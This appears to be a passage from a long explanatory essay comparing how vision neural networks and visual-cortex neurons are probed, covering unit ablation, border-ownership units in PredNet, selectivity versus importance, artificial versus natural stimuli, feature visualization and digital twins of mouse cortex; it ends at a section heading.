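Ablation can show whether a network uses a unit. In the simplest form, a researcher fixes the unit's output at zero, runs the network on a set of images or videos, and compares its performance with that of the intact network. The difference includes every effect the unit has through later layers, which would be hard to add up from its projective field.

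Border ownership is a good case for combining ablation with tuning. Physiologists usually assume that neurons with this tuning help separate objects from their background, but experiments on a network trained to predict video suggest they might have another use.

### Four squares and one edge

Von der Heydt (2015), in *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex*, recalls recording from a monkey neuron that responded to one side of a square but not to the opposite side. At first this was unremarkable, because the two sides of a light square on a dark background have opposite contrast, and simple cells often respond to only one polarity. But when he swapped the colours of the square and the background, the neuron still preferred the same side. Its receptive field covered only a short piece of the edge, so the preference had to depend on parts of the image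 outside the receptive field.

The standard test uses four images. In each one, a side of a square runs through the middle of the receptive field:

| Image | Square | Background | Edge in the field, left to right | Owner of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light, on the left | Dark | Light, dark | Left |
| 2 | Dark, on the right | Light | Light, dark | Right |
| 3 | Dark, on the left | Light | Dark, light | Left |
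| 4 | Light, on the right | Dark | Dark, light | Right |

Three imaginary units show why all four are necessary:

| Unit prefers | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges that are light on the left | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Light squares | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Edges owned by the left side | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

Comparing images 1 and 4 simply moves a light square from left to right. This also reverses the contrast of the edge, so the polarity unit gives 10 and 0 and seems to prefer squares on the left. Images 1 and 2 have identical edges in the receptive field, and the polarity unit responds equally to both. The brightness of the square still changes along with its side, however, so the unit that prefers light squares gives 10 and 4. Images 3 and 4 repeat the comparison with the brightness reversed, and that unit's preference flips. Only the ownership unit prefers the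 same side in both comparisons. The border-ownership index combines them:

BOI = (R₁ − R₂ + R₃ − R₄) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄)

It is 0 for the polarity unit and the light-square unit, and 12/28, or 0.43, for the ownership unit.

The test works only if the shared edge falls inside the receptive field and the images differ only outside it. *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex* (2021) reports that, with this precaution, 350 of 685 well-isolated units in macaque V4 were selective for border ownership.

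Physiologists have also broken the square's outline into eight fragments, four edges and four corners, to find out which parts of the surroundings affect a neuron's response. They kept one edge in the receptive field and added the other fragments in various combinations. In the V2 neuron that von der Heydt illustrates, most fragments on the preferred side raised the response and fragments on the other side lowered it. Without the edge in the receptive field, the fragments had no effect. As with a pair of bars, subtracting a fragment's effect without the edge from its effect with the edge gives the interaction term.

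### PredNet and its error units

Lotter, Kreiman and Cox introduced PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video, in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (2016). Nobody tells it what the objects are or where they end. Each of its four layers contains representation units, which produce a prediction, and error units, which compare the prediction with a target. In the lowest layer the target is the actual frame. If A is the target and P the prediction, two error units respond with

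max(0, A − P) and max(0, P − A)

A target of 5 and a prediction of 3 give errors of 2 and 0. The layer above filters and pools these errors to make its own target, which it then predicts. The representation units also pass signals down from layer to layer, so the network has feedback as well as recurrence. The training videos came from cameras mounted on cars in Germany.

Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2020), in *A neural network trained for prediction mimics diverse features of biological neurons*, compared PredNet with the visual system. Their 2018 preprint, *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, describes an experiment on end-stopping that also removes something from the network. The researchers found each unit's best orientation, showed it bars of increasing length, and computed

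length suppression = 100 × (largest response − response to longest bar) / largest response

Many units responded less to long bars than to short ones, an effect called length suppression. A proposed explanation is that lines in natural scenes tend to continue, so the ends of a long bar predict its middle and leave little error to signal. If the prediction comes from a higher layer, cutting the feedback should weaken the effect. Lotter and colleagues set the feedback weights from the layer above to zero, which reduced length suppression by a median of 16 per cent in error units and 33 per cent in target units. Representation units showed little suppression to begin with and did not change significantly. Physiologists had already done the equivalent experiment in macaques and found that cooling V2 reduced length suppression in V1.

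Cutting feedback had a similar effect in both systems, which is good evidence that feedback contributes to end-stopping in both. But the experiment measured the units' tuning after the cut, so it explains where the tuning comes from rather than what it does for the network's predictions.

Another test used an illusory contour, the edge of a square suggested by four partly cut-away circles. Error units in the second-lowest layer responded to the illusory edge one time step later than to a real line. On an index where 0 means no preference, their preference for the illusion over two similar figures without one averaged 0.09 and 0.14. The corresponding values for V1 neurons in the upper layers of cortex were 0.19 and 0.31 in one monkey and 0.10 and 0.16 in another. The averages were positive for every type of unit tested, but only half were significantly above 0.

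Some of PredNet's other resemblances to the brain follow almost directly from its design. Neurons in inferior temporal cortex respond more strongly when an image breaks a learned sequence. After 800 rounds of training on five pairs of images, PredNet's top error units responded 108 per cent more to an unexpected second image than to the expected one. But an error unit has to respond more when a prediction fails, so this mainly confirms that the network had learned the pairs. The increase in the representation units, which do not compute errors, was only 18 to 30 per cent. Error units also fire when an object suddenly appears or disappears, as many cortical neurons do, and this too is largely because a prediction has failed. Even an untrained PredNet responded more to caricatures of faces than to average faces, perhaps because caricatures have stronger contrast and sharper edges. Training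 on rotating faces increased the effect. Lotter and colleagues claim only that PredNet is sufficient to produce these phenomena, not that a brain must work the same way.

### Border ownership in PredNet

Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025), in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, ran the four-square test on PredNet. They first mapped each unit's receptive field by showing a single white or black pixel at every position on a grey background. A unit was a candidate if its field included the centre of the image and fitted inside a circle with a radius of 20 pixels. The squares were 50 pixels wide with one side centred in the image, so the nearest corner was 25 pixels from the centre and outside any candidate's field.

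The researchers showed the squares at ten orientations, for 20 time steps each, and averaged the index over orientations, taking the preferred side into account. They then shuffled the labels for the side of the square 5,000 times and counted a candidate as a border-ownership unit if its average differed significantly from the shuffled averages (p < 0.05).

Between 20 and 40 per cent of the candidate error units in the upper three layers passed, including 133 units in the third layer from the bottom. In the lowest layer, 8.7 per cent passed, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Representation units in the two middle layers also passed more often than chance. As with the shuffling test for orientation, a unit with only a slight preference can pass if that preference is consistent.

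The index is hard to compare with that of neurons. Some of PredNet's units can have negative outputs, so Ye and colleagues added 1 to every response before computing the index. Adding 1 changed one unit's index at a particular time step from 0.68 to 0.015. How the units behaved when the stimulus changed is better evidence that they match neurons.

On average, the border-ownership units kept their preferred side when the squares moved or changed size, and a substantial number did so over a wide range of orientations. Fragments of the outline also had more effect when the edge was in the receptive field, and those on the non-preferred side suppressed the units more. But in PredNet, fragments on both sides often changed the response in the same direction by different amounts, whereas in macaques, fragments on the preferred side weakly excite the neurons and those on the other side strongly inhibit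 them. Ye and colleagues suspect the difference arises because PredNet has no separate classes of excitatory and inhibitory units.

Border-ownership neurons also show hysteresis, meaning that their response depends on earlier stimuli. Ye and colleagues showed a square for four time steps and then replaced it with an edge that ran right across the image, so that neither side owned it. The units kept responding differently depending on which side the square had been on, although the images were now identical. When a square on the opposite side replaced the original one, the preference soon reversed. The preference also faded faster when a simple pattern gave way to plain grey, so the lasting difference was not just a slow decay of any response. Neurons in macaque V1 and V2 behave similarly, and O'Herron and von der Heydt (2013) also found that when the ambiguous edge moves to a new place on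 the retina, the ownership signal transfers to the neurons there. The PredNet experiments did not test such transfers.

To find out which part of the training mattered, Ye and colleagues trained another PredNet on sequences in which every frame was the same. It had no significant share of border-ownership units, whereas a network trained on moving videos at half the frame rate did. The tuning therefore depends on training with changing images, at least in PredNet. Ye and colleagues also cite networks trained to segment images that have border-ownership units, so the tuning can arise in other ways.

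Even networks without feedback can learn to judge border ownership. In *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation*, Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026) trained AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 to decide which of two overlapping rectangles owned their shared border. The networks succeeded even with broken outlines, but relied heavily on places where contours met. Networks trained only on outlines scored near chance on solid rectangles. These results concern the networks' final answers, so they don't show that a unit with a small receptive field signals ownership as a V2 neuron does.

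### Removing the border-ownership units

Ye and colleagues then silenced border-ownership units by fixing their outputs at zero. For comparison, they silenced equal numbers of candidates from the same part of the network that had failed the ownership test. Both groups had receptive fields at the centre of the image, so the comparison does not merely show that the centre matters. The measure was

relative loss = (error after ablation − error before) / error before

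where the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. If it rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the relative loss is 0.2. It was important to measure the prediction itself, because adding up the responses of silenced error units would have made the damaged network look more accurate.

The test videos were 20 frames long, and in 40 of them a single square moved steadily across the image. Ye and colleagues removed increasingly large random sets of units, plotted the loss against the number removed, and compared the slopes. In most parts of the network, removing border-ownership units increased the loss more than removing other units.

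One possible reason was that the border-ownership units responded more strongly to the videos. To test this, the researchers compared subsets of the two groups whose response strengths did not differ significantly, and found the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in most cases with videos of up to five squares moving in random directions.

The evidence from natural videos is weaker. On 41 driving clips that PredNet had not seen in training, border-ownership units mattered more than other units among the third layer's error units. But the losses from removing units were smaller and the clips varied widely, which left too little statistical power to repeat the test with matched response strengths. The test on natural videos is still more important than the tests with squares, because the researchers had chosen the border-ownership units for their consistent responses to squares. In the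 single-square videos, a square of the same size passed through the centre of the image, where the selection test had placed an edge. Units that reliably distinguish squares in different positions could be expected to help predict where a square goes next.

WashU's *Franken and Wessel win NIH grant to study how artificial and biological* calls the ownership signals critical to the task and reports that accuracy "dropped substantially" without them. The published comparison supports the more limited claim that removing these units hurts prediction more than removing similar units does.

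Ablation also removes a unit's whole response, including the part unrelated to ownership. A unit that responds to an edge with 10 or 4, depending on the edge's owner, also signals that an edge is present. Replacing both responses with 7 would keep that signal and remove only the information about the owner. If prediction then suffered as much as after full ablation, there would be much stronger evidence that ownership information helps prediction. Ye and colleagues suggest that it helps because the pixels of an object usually move together, but acknowledge that they have not shown how the units contribute.

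Earlier recordings by Franken point to a possible source of the ownership signal in the brain. Von der Heydt describes a model in which "grouping cells" in a higher area add up edge signals that could belong to one object and send feedback to the neurons that signal those edges. *Grouping cells in primate visual cortex* (Franken and Reynolds, 2024) reports such cells. They are less strongly tuned to contrast polarity than border-ownership cells, which suggests that grouping cells keep track of where a surface is, while border-ownership cells link its location to features such as contrast. According to WashU Medicine's *New papers unveil insights into how the brain processes complex visual input*, the grouping signal in V4 is fast, persists through a brief interruption of the scene, and transfers to other cells when the eyes move.

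The NIH grant *Exploring How Scene Segmentation Circuits Aid in Predicting Future Visual Input* (2024), which ran until August 2026, funded experiments on the question the ablation left open. Its aims were to find which kinds of training video produce border-ownership units and how those units improve prediction, using both networks and primates.

### When tuning and contribution part

In PredNet, the units with the tuning of interest contributed more than their neighbours. Other experiments have found little connection between how selective a unit is and how much it matters. Many of them measure selectivity for categories of image, such as cats or cars. *Feature contamination* (2024) uses an index of this kind:

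selectivity = (μ_max − μ) / (|μ_max| + |μ|)

Here μ_max is the unit's average response to its preferred category and μ is its average over all categories (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Take a network that has to tell cats from dogs, with two units that feed a score for "cat":

| Unit | Response to cats | Response to dogs | Selectivity | Weight to the score | Difference it makes to the score |
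|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0.09 | 1 | 2 |

Unit A is much more selective, but unit B provides 2 of the 2.8 points that separate cats from dogs. Removing B does more harm than removing A because B has a larger outgoing weight, which tuning curves don't measure.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that a unit's selectivity for categories poorly predicts its importance in trained networks. Networks that performed well on new images depended less on any single unit. The researchers suggested that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well.

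A reply the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but found that it badly damages accuracy for some categories. If a network recognises 1,000 equally common categories and its accuracy on one of them falls from 80 to 30 per cent, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. A selective unit can therefore look dispensable when judged by overall accuracy, even if it matters a great deal for a few categories. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most categories, some for particular ones, and some for none.

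The reply weakens the case that selective units are unimportant, but we still can't infer a unit's contribution from its tuning. Whether a unit matters depends on the network and the measure of performance. Ye and colleagues found a clear effect with moving squares partly because they measured something that information about squares should improve.

Attention experiments test the same inference by strengthening units instead of removing them. Attending to a feature tends to strengthen the responses of neurons that prefer it and weaken those of neurons that prefer something else. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, applied this rule to a deep convolutional network, adjusting each unit according to its tuning. Changes of the size seen in the brain improved the network's performance about as much as attention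 improves performance in animals and people. But the benefit of adjusting earlier layers this way did not carry through the network well. Adjusting those units according to their calculated effect on later layers worked better.

In the example of cats and dogs, increasing A's response to a cat by 10 per cent adds 0.1 to the score, while the same increase in B adds 0.6. Attention that favours A, the more sharply tuned unit, therefore raises the score less than attention that favours B. An early unit's effect passes through many more stages than A's or B's and can change sign on the way. Lindsay and Miller's experiment is useful evidence because it separates tuning from effect across a whole layer without removing any units.

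### What ablation misses

A unit can matter even if removing it does no harm, because another unit may do the same job. Suppose that A and B each give 1 when an edge is present, and a later unit combines them in one of three ways:

| Later unit's response | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, A + B − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

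In the top row, removing A or B alone has no effect, so testing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters. In the bottom row, removing either one abolishes the response, so each seems responsible for all of it. The separate losses add up to the joint loss only in the middle row. Removing units in groups, as Ye and colleagues did, can expose the redundancy seen in the top row. Their straight-line fits assume that the loss grows in proportion to the number of units removed, as in the middle row, so a slope is best read as an average over many combinations.

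Other units may also compensate for the missing one. A network with frozen weights cannot relearn, but PredNet makes a new prediction at every time step, and its remaining error units continue to correct it. A small drop in performance may therefore mean that these corrections made up for the missing signal. If the researcher retrains the network after the ablation, full recovery would show that the task can be done without the unit, although the original network may have relied on it.

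Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance if later layers never normally receive a response of zero from it. For example, if a unit's response always lies between 5 and 6, a later unit that computes max(0, 6 − response) normally outputs between 0 and 1. Silencing the first unit raises the later unit's output to 6, which could disrupt everything that follows, even if the variation between 5 and 6 carried nothing useful. Fixing the first unit's response at its average of 5.5 would remove the same information but keep the later unit's output at a normal 0.5.

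Setting units to zero is less of a concern for PredNet's error units, because they output zero whenever a prediction is correct. But holding dozens of them at zero for 20 frames, while their neighbours signal large errors, may create combinations of responses that never occurred in training. Silencing the comparison units in the same way controls for part of this problem, but not all of it if border-ownership units have stronger connections to the rest of the network than the comparison units do, since silencing them would then cause more disruption. Repeating the experiment with units held at their average responses instead of zero would help separate that disruption from the loss of information.

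## Whether simple stimuli show how a unit treats natural images

Inferring a unit's function from its tuning assumes that the probe measured the tuning correctly. Placing the stimulus carefully removes some errors, but the measured tuning may still not hold for natural images. The network learned from photographs or videos, while the researcher tests it with bars, gratings and plain shapes. A unit may treat an edge in a photograph differently from the same edge on a grey background.

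### One slice through a nonlinear function

A unit's response depends on all the pixels in its receptive field. A tuning curve shows how the response changes as one property of the image varies, such as the angle of a bar. If the unit is nonlinear, the curve may peak at a different value when the rest of the image changes. Bars on grey also differ greatly from the photographs used to train the network. Training adjusted the weights based on the network's responses to those photographs, so nothing directly constrained its responses to bars.

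Adding texture can even reverse a unit's orientation preference. Let V and H be the strengths of a vertical and a horizontal contour, and T the strength of a fine texture around them. A unit takes input from two rectified units, A and B:

A = max(0, V − T)

B = max(0, H + T − 1)

response = A + 2B

| Texture (T) | Vertical contour (V = 1, H = 0) | Horizontal contour (V = 0, H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
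| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

The unit prefers vertical on a plain background but horizontal on a textured one. Testing texture separately would not reveal this change, because texture without a contour gives a response of 0. The tuning curve for plain bars is correct for plain bars, but it can't be assumed to hold for tree bark or fur.

A first-layer unit cannot reverse its preference in this way. It computes one weighted sum of the pixels, so superimposing the same texture on two bars adds the same amount to both sums. Rectification may then make the two responses equal, but it cannot make the smaller one larger. Reversal becomes possible in the second layer, where a unit combines rectified inputs.

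### The dispute in neuroscience

Physiologists have debated the same problem for decades. In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays on it. Felsen and Dan's *A natural approach to studying vision* (2005) argued that natural stimuli are vital for understanding how the brain handles what an animal actually sees. Rust and Movshon's *In praise of artifice* (2005) argued that researchers should instead build models with artificial stimuli and use natural ones only to test them.

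Olshausen and Field (2005), in *How close are we to understanding V1?*, had put a number on the case for natural stimuli. They estimated that electrodes, which tend to pick up the most active cells, may have missed as many as 60 per cent of V1 neurons. Models explained roughly 40 per cent of the variation in the remaining neurons' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.4 gives 0.16, so about 85 per cent of what V1 does was still unexplained. They blamed this partly on the stimuli. Spots and gratings suit linear systems, and responses to them need not predict how a nonlinear system responds to anything else. Since researchers cannot test every image, Olshausen and Field thought the nonlinearities that matter for vision were most likely to appear with the kinds of image the system evolved to handle. (Only the second factor in their estimate concerns stimuli. The first would be just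 as large if every experiment had used photographs.)

Rust and Movshon's main objection is that the contents of natural images are correlated in ways nobody fully understands. Suppose that 50 of 100 photographs contain grass, and that animals appear in 45 of those and in 5 of the others. A neuron that fires at 10 spikes per second for grass and does not respond to animals will average 9 for photographs with animals and 1 for photographs without, so it will look like an animal detector. Statistical corrections require assumptions about how the neuron works, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. An artificial image of an animal without grass would show directly whether the neuron responds to animals.

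Rust and Movshon also argue that physiologists used artificial stimuli to discover every mechanism they added to the early models of V1. Those models consisted of one or two linear filters and a threshold. The later additions were more filters, several mechanisms that adjust a cell's sensitivity to brightness and contrast, adaptation to past stimuli, and suppression from the surround. Most of the models tested on natural scenes were versions of the early ones, so a model that fails on natural scenes may lack some of these known mechanisms. If a model that included all of them also failed, researchers would have to go back to artificial stimuli to find what was missing.

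This is a good account of how to find mechanisms, but it leaves open how well the resulting models work. Rust and Movshon write that nobody has shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the updated model cannot capture. They also acknowledge that nobody could yet fit the whole updated model to a single cell, so nobody could have shown such a failure.

### The same feature in two kinds of image

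In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) directly measured how the surrounding image affected the responses of V1 cells in cats. They used each cell's responses to patches of natural photographs to work out its preferred features, which looked like small patches of grating. For every photograph, they then made a random pattern with the same overall contrast and the same amount of the preferred feature. If only that feature mattered, the cell should have responded equally to both.

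Complex cells were more sensitive to the feature when it appeared in the photographs. This held for 24 features from 14 cells, and for ten more cells whose feature the researchers had chosen from responses to gratings. The 14 simple cells showed no difference. Further tests with synthetic images showed that the effect came from the phases of the gratings that make up a photograph rather than their strengths.

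This result offers evidence for both sides. The standard energy model of a complex cell does not predict it, and an experiment with gratings alone would not have revealed it. But the features estimated from photographs resembled those that gratings identify, and only the strength of the cell's response to its feature changed. The researchers also needed artificial images to find the cause, as Rust and Movshon would expect. The difference between simple and complex cells also fits the arithmetic of the texture example, since a simple cell behaves roughly like one filter followed by a threshold.

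Models built from simple stimuli have had some success in predicting responses to natural scenes. Mante and colleagues, for example, used gratings of varying brightness and contrast to build such a model for neurons early in the visual pathway (Medical Xpress, 2008). Whether that success extends further is still disputed. For the retina, Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch (2022), in *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes*, describe the transfer from simple stimuli to natural ones as an assumption that experiments are only now testing. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) is more critical, calling a limited set of simple stimuli inadequate for identifying the key properties of V1 responses.

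Some of the practical objections to photographs matter less in a network. A researcher can show a unit millions of them without noise or fatigue, and know exactly which images the network was trained on. Correlations between grass and animals are still a problem, but the researcher can cut the animal out and paste it onto another background. Rust and Movshon accept that natural images may be the best or only way to begin studying neurons with complex properties and unknown circuitry, and this exception applies to units in deep layers. Entezari and Bair worked in roughly this order, using photographs to find AlexNet's blur-boundary units and then proposing artificial stimuli to test them.

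### Three ways to look for a preference

Besides using controlled stimuli, a researcher can search a collection of photographs for those that activate a unit most strongly, or synthesise an image that does so. Synthesis, which machine-learning researchers call feature visualization, usually starts from random noise. The researcher computes the derivative of the unit's response with respect to each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the response, and repeats this many times. Most methods also penalise noisy detail or restrict the image in other ways, because otherwise the result tends to look like static.

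The three methods would give different answers for the unit in the texture example. Plain bars show a preference for vertical. If no contour or texture in the photographs is stronger than 1, no photograph can produce a response above 2, and the top photographs all contain horizontal contours in dense texture. Synthesis isn't bound by that limit, so if it can make contours and texture three times as strong, an exaggerated version of the same pattern can produce a response of 2 × (3 + 3 − 1) = 10. Neither the top photographs nor the synthesised image would show that the unit also responds to vertical contours on smooth surfaces.

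Another weakness of top photographs is that they depend on the collection, which may not contain the unit's ideal image, and on an arbitrary cut-off for "top". Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that when strong responses are rare, most images above the cut-off are only just above it. Slightly moving the cut-off can then replace many of the examples and change what the unit seems to prefer.

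They propose weighting images instead of selecting them. Each image's weight is proportional to

(how common the image is) × exp(β × response)

where β sets how strongly the weighting favours large responses. Take four equally common images with responses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 0.69, their weights are in the ratio 1:2:4:8. A small change in β shifts these weights slightly, whereas moving a cut-off from 1.9 to 2.1 removes the third image altogether. In a toy example with two-dimensional data, Zhou and colleagues raised the target for the average response by a small step. The selection made by a cut-off changed 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as the weighted one did.

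To get images from this weighted distribution, they steer an image generator with the response, and they tested the method on the vision transformer DINOv3. But Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) note in *VITAL* that when a method relies on a generative model, it is unclear which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the generator.

Görgün and colleagues try to improve synthesis without one. They find that simply maximising a response tends to fill the image with repeated patterns, particularly in newer and larger networks. Their own method adjusts the image until the responses in earlier layers have the same spread of values as those produced by real photographs. This discourages repetition, which would produce high values across a whole feature map, unless real photographs produce them too. They also weight each earlier response by its relevance to the unit,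 because a unit for birds' beaks may often be active at the same time as units for grass without depending on them. For units inside the network, the real photographs are patches that drive the unit strongly. The resulting pictures are easier to recognise, but any bias in the choice of patches carries over to them.

Controlled stimuli avoid most of these problems. They can show weak and intermediate responses as well as the strongest, and they separate properties that occur together in photographs. But they don't show the effect of anything the researcher did not think to vary. In the texture example, repeating the orientation test on several backgrounds would reveal the reversal.

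### Do synthesised images explain a unit?

One way to judge an explanation of a unit is to see whether it helps people predict the unit's response. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) describes a test in which people saw reference images for a feature map in a convolutional network, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. With synthesised reference images, they chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs, they were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident. Photographs had the advantage in most layers, for both experts and lay people.

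Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They asked people which of two square patches of an image would change the unit's response more if covered. Synthesised images gave no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives such as strongly activating photographs. The task should have suited synthesised images, which are supposed to contain only what drives the unit, without incidental details such as the grass around an animal.

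Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a network processes synthesised images the way it processes photographs. They used the output units of Inception-V1, a classifier from the mid-2010s, because each unit's preferred category is known. For each category, they compared the activity that a synthesised image produced in every layer with the activity that photographs produced. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0.

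The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, responses to a synthesised cat and a photograph of a cat were about as dissimilar as responses to photographs of a cat and an aeroplane. The final unit therefore responds strongly to both cat images, but mostly through different units in the earlier layers. The test covered only output units and one popular method of synthesis, so images synthesised for units in early layers, whose preferred patterns are simpler, might score higher.

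The same researchers also built networks in which synthesised images are completely misleading. Let D be a unit that responds to doughnuts and F one that responds to feathers. E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and k is a large constant, say 100. They wired a new unit so that

response = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is 0 and the unit responds as F does. During synthesis, E is 0, so the second term is 0 and the unit responds as D does. Synthesis therefore produces an image of a doughnut, although the unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. With such circuits on all the output units, Inception-V1's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In ResNet-50, a different method made all 512 units in a layer produce nearly identical synthesised images without changing the network's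 accuracy.

The same construction works for bars. A classifier could easily tell a bar on a grey background from a photograph, so someone could use one to give a unit any tuning curve for bars without changing its responses to photographs. There is no reason to think that ordinary training builds such circuits, but because they are possible, a researcher must assume something about the network to infer a unit's responses to photographs from its responses to another kind of image.

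Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on how well a unit's maximum and minimum responses can predict its response to other images. Suppose that a unit's lowest response is 0 and its highest is 10, and that we know which images produce them. For any other image, a guess of 5 can't be wrong by more than 5. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the function is a neural network or that it is piecewise linear, as a rectified network is. Nor can we reliably tell whether a new image will produce a response nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Better predictions can be guaranteed only under very strong assumptions, such as that the unit computes a linear function of a single input.

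These are worst cases, and real units must be far more regular than the theorem requires, because people who saw synthesised images predicted responses correctly 82 per cent of the time. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images alongside photographs to suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct check on whether a network's tuning holds outside its training images. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, they fitted a digital twin to recordings from neurons in mouse visual cortex, using only natural videos, and then gave the twin and the animals the same artificial stimuli.

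Most of the twin is a shared core, which turns video into a large set of features. The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted the remaining parts to new mice. These parts correct for where the mouse is looking, account for its running and pupil size, and give each recorded neuron its own output. That output is a weighted sum of the core's features at one location, so each recorded neuron has one counterpart in the model.

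The tuning test covered about 30,000 neurons from V1 and three neighbouring areas in three new mice. The researchers measured tuning for orientation and direction with pink noise, a random pattern with both coarse and fine detail, which they made drift in one direction or favour one orientation. They measured preferred position by flashing blurred dots. They had not fitted any part of the twin to responses to either stimulus.

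| Property | Neurons compared | Agreement between twin and animal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred orientation | Selectivity index above 0.5 (11 per cent of neurons) | Median difference of 4° |
| Preferred orientation | Selectivity index above 0.3 (43 per cent) | Median difference of 7° |
| Preferred direction | Strongly tuned neurons | Close match |
| Preferred position | Neurons most selective for position | Median distance of about 2° of visual angle |

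Two orientations can differ by at most 90°, so random guesses would have a median difference of 45°. Noise in the recordings must also account for some of the 4° to 7°. The strength of orientation and direction tuning matched well too. This matters because the researchers picked neurons for the table's comparisons by how selective their counterparts in the twin were, which could have left out selective neurons whose counterparts were wrongly unselective.

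The figures don't cover every neuron. More than half had an orientation index of 0.3 or less, and most were not strongly selective for the position of the dots. Preferred orientation and position are also among the simplest properties a visual neuron has. Pink noise is probably closer to the usual input of a model of natural video than a thin bar on grey would be, since it shares the broad mix of coarse and fine detail found in natural scenes.

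Wang and colleagues note that earlier models trained on natural videos had struggled with artificial stimuli, so the twin could still have failed badly. Broader training helped. With the shared core, 16 minutes of video from a new mouse were enough to predict responses to drifting patches of grating with a median score above 0.55, where 1 is the best score possible given the noise in the recordings. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of video to do as well.

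The result is encouraging for the use of artificial stimuli because it shows that a neuron's responses to natural video contain enough information to recover its tuning for noise and dots. The usual inference goes the other way, from tuning to responses to natural video, and the result does not establish that it works. Mante and colleagues tested that inference, but only early in the visual pathway.

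### The units inside a twin

The twin's outputs can match neurons even if its internal units don't. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, examined this in a different family of twins. They trained eight models with the same objective on the same V1 recordings from three freely moving mice, varying only the encoder, which processes each video frame before the network combines frames over time. They then showed each frozen encoder gratings and measured the tuning of its 108 output units, none of which they had fitted to a particular neuron.

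The units had recognisable tuning for orientation, spatial frequency, contrast and phase. Their typical orientation selectivity and preferred spatial frequency were broadly within the range for mouse V1. Training on natural video alone can therefore produce V1-like tuning in units that have no assigned neuron. But the spread of tuning differed between encoders, even among models that predicted the neurons about equally well.

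The encoders also differed in how much information about orientation they passed on. Two models predicted held-out neural responses almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. Lima and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to sort gratings into eight orientations from each encoder's outputs. It scored 78 per cent with one model and 61 per cent with the other, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. They describe their comparison with mouse V1 as a reference range and do not claim that individual units correspond to neurons. Eight encoders of one general design are too few to show which features of an encoder cause the differences, but they do show that a good match at the output does not determine how the internal units are tuned.

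### From twins to networks trained on a task

The mouse twin's success does not show that bars and gratings also give a reliable picture of units in AlexNet or DINOv3. Each of the twin's outputs had a recorded neuron as its target, and the researchers could check whether the two still agreed on unfamiliar stimuli. A unit in a classifier has no such target, because training rewards the network for naming the object, and any set of internal units that achieves this will do. When a researcher shows the unit a bar, the measured response is the unit's true response to that bar, so there is nothing for it to match.

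It is uncertain whether such a unit's responses to bars predict its responses to photographs, and the twin experiment did not test this for any unit. The mouse's neurons might have similar preferences across many kinds of image because of how the brain develops, or because natural video and drifting noise engage the same early filters. A twin that imitates these neurons well would share that consistency, but a network trained to classify photographs might not. Geirhos and colleagues found low similarity between synthesised images and photographs in a network trained to classify photographs.

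In a network, a researcher can fit a model of a unit to its responses to controlled stimuli, use the model to predict its responses to thousands of photographs, and compare the predictions with the real values. Physiologists can rarely make this check so thoroughly. Rust and Movshon proposed the test for neurons, and Pospisil and colleagues made an informal version of it when they checked AlexNet's most V4-like units against photographs. When the predictions fail, the researcher can use the photographs with the largest errors to decide what to add to the next set of controlled stimuli, such as a textured background behind the bar.

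## Whether single units are the right thing to probe

Most probing experiments treat the unit as the natural thing to test, much as a physiologist tests a neuron. But a layer with 256 units outputs 256 numbers at each image position, and the network may use a distributed code, in which a pattern across many of these numbers represents a property of the image. Testing units one at a time can then give confusing tuning curves even if the layer represents the property clearly.

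### The same information on different axes

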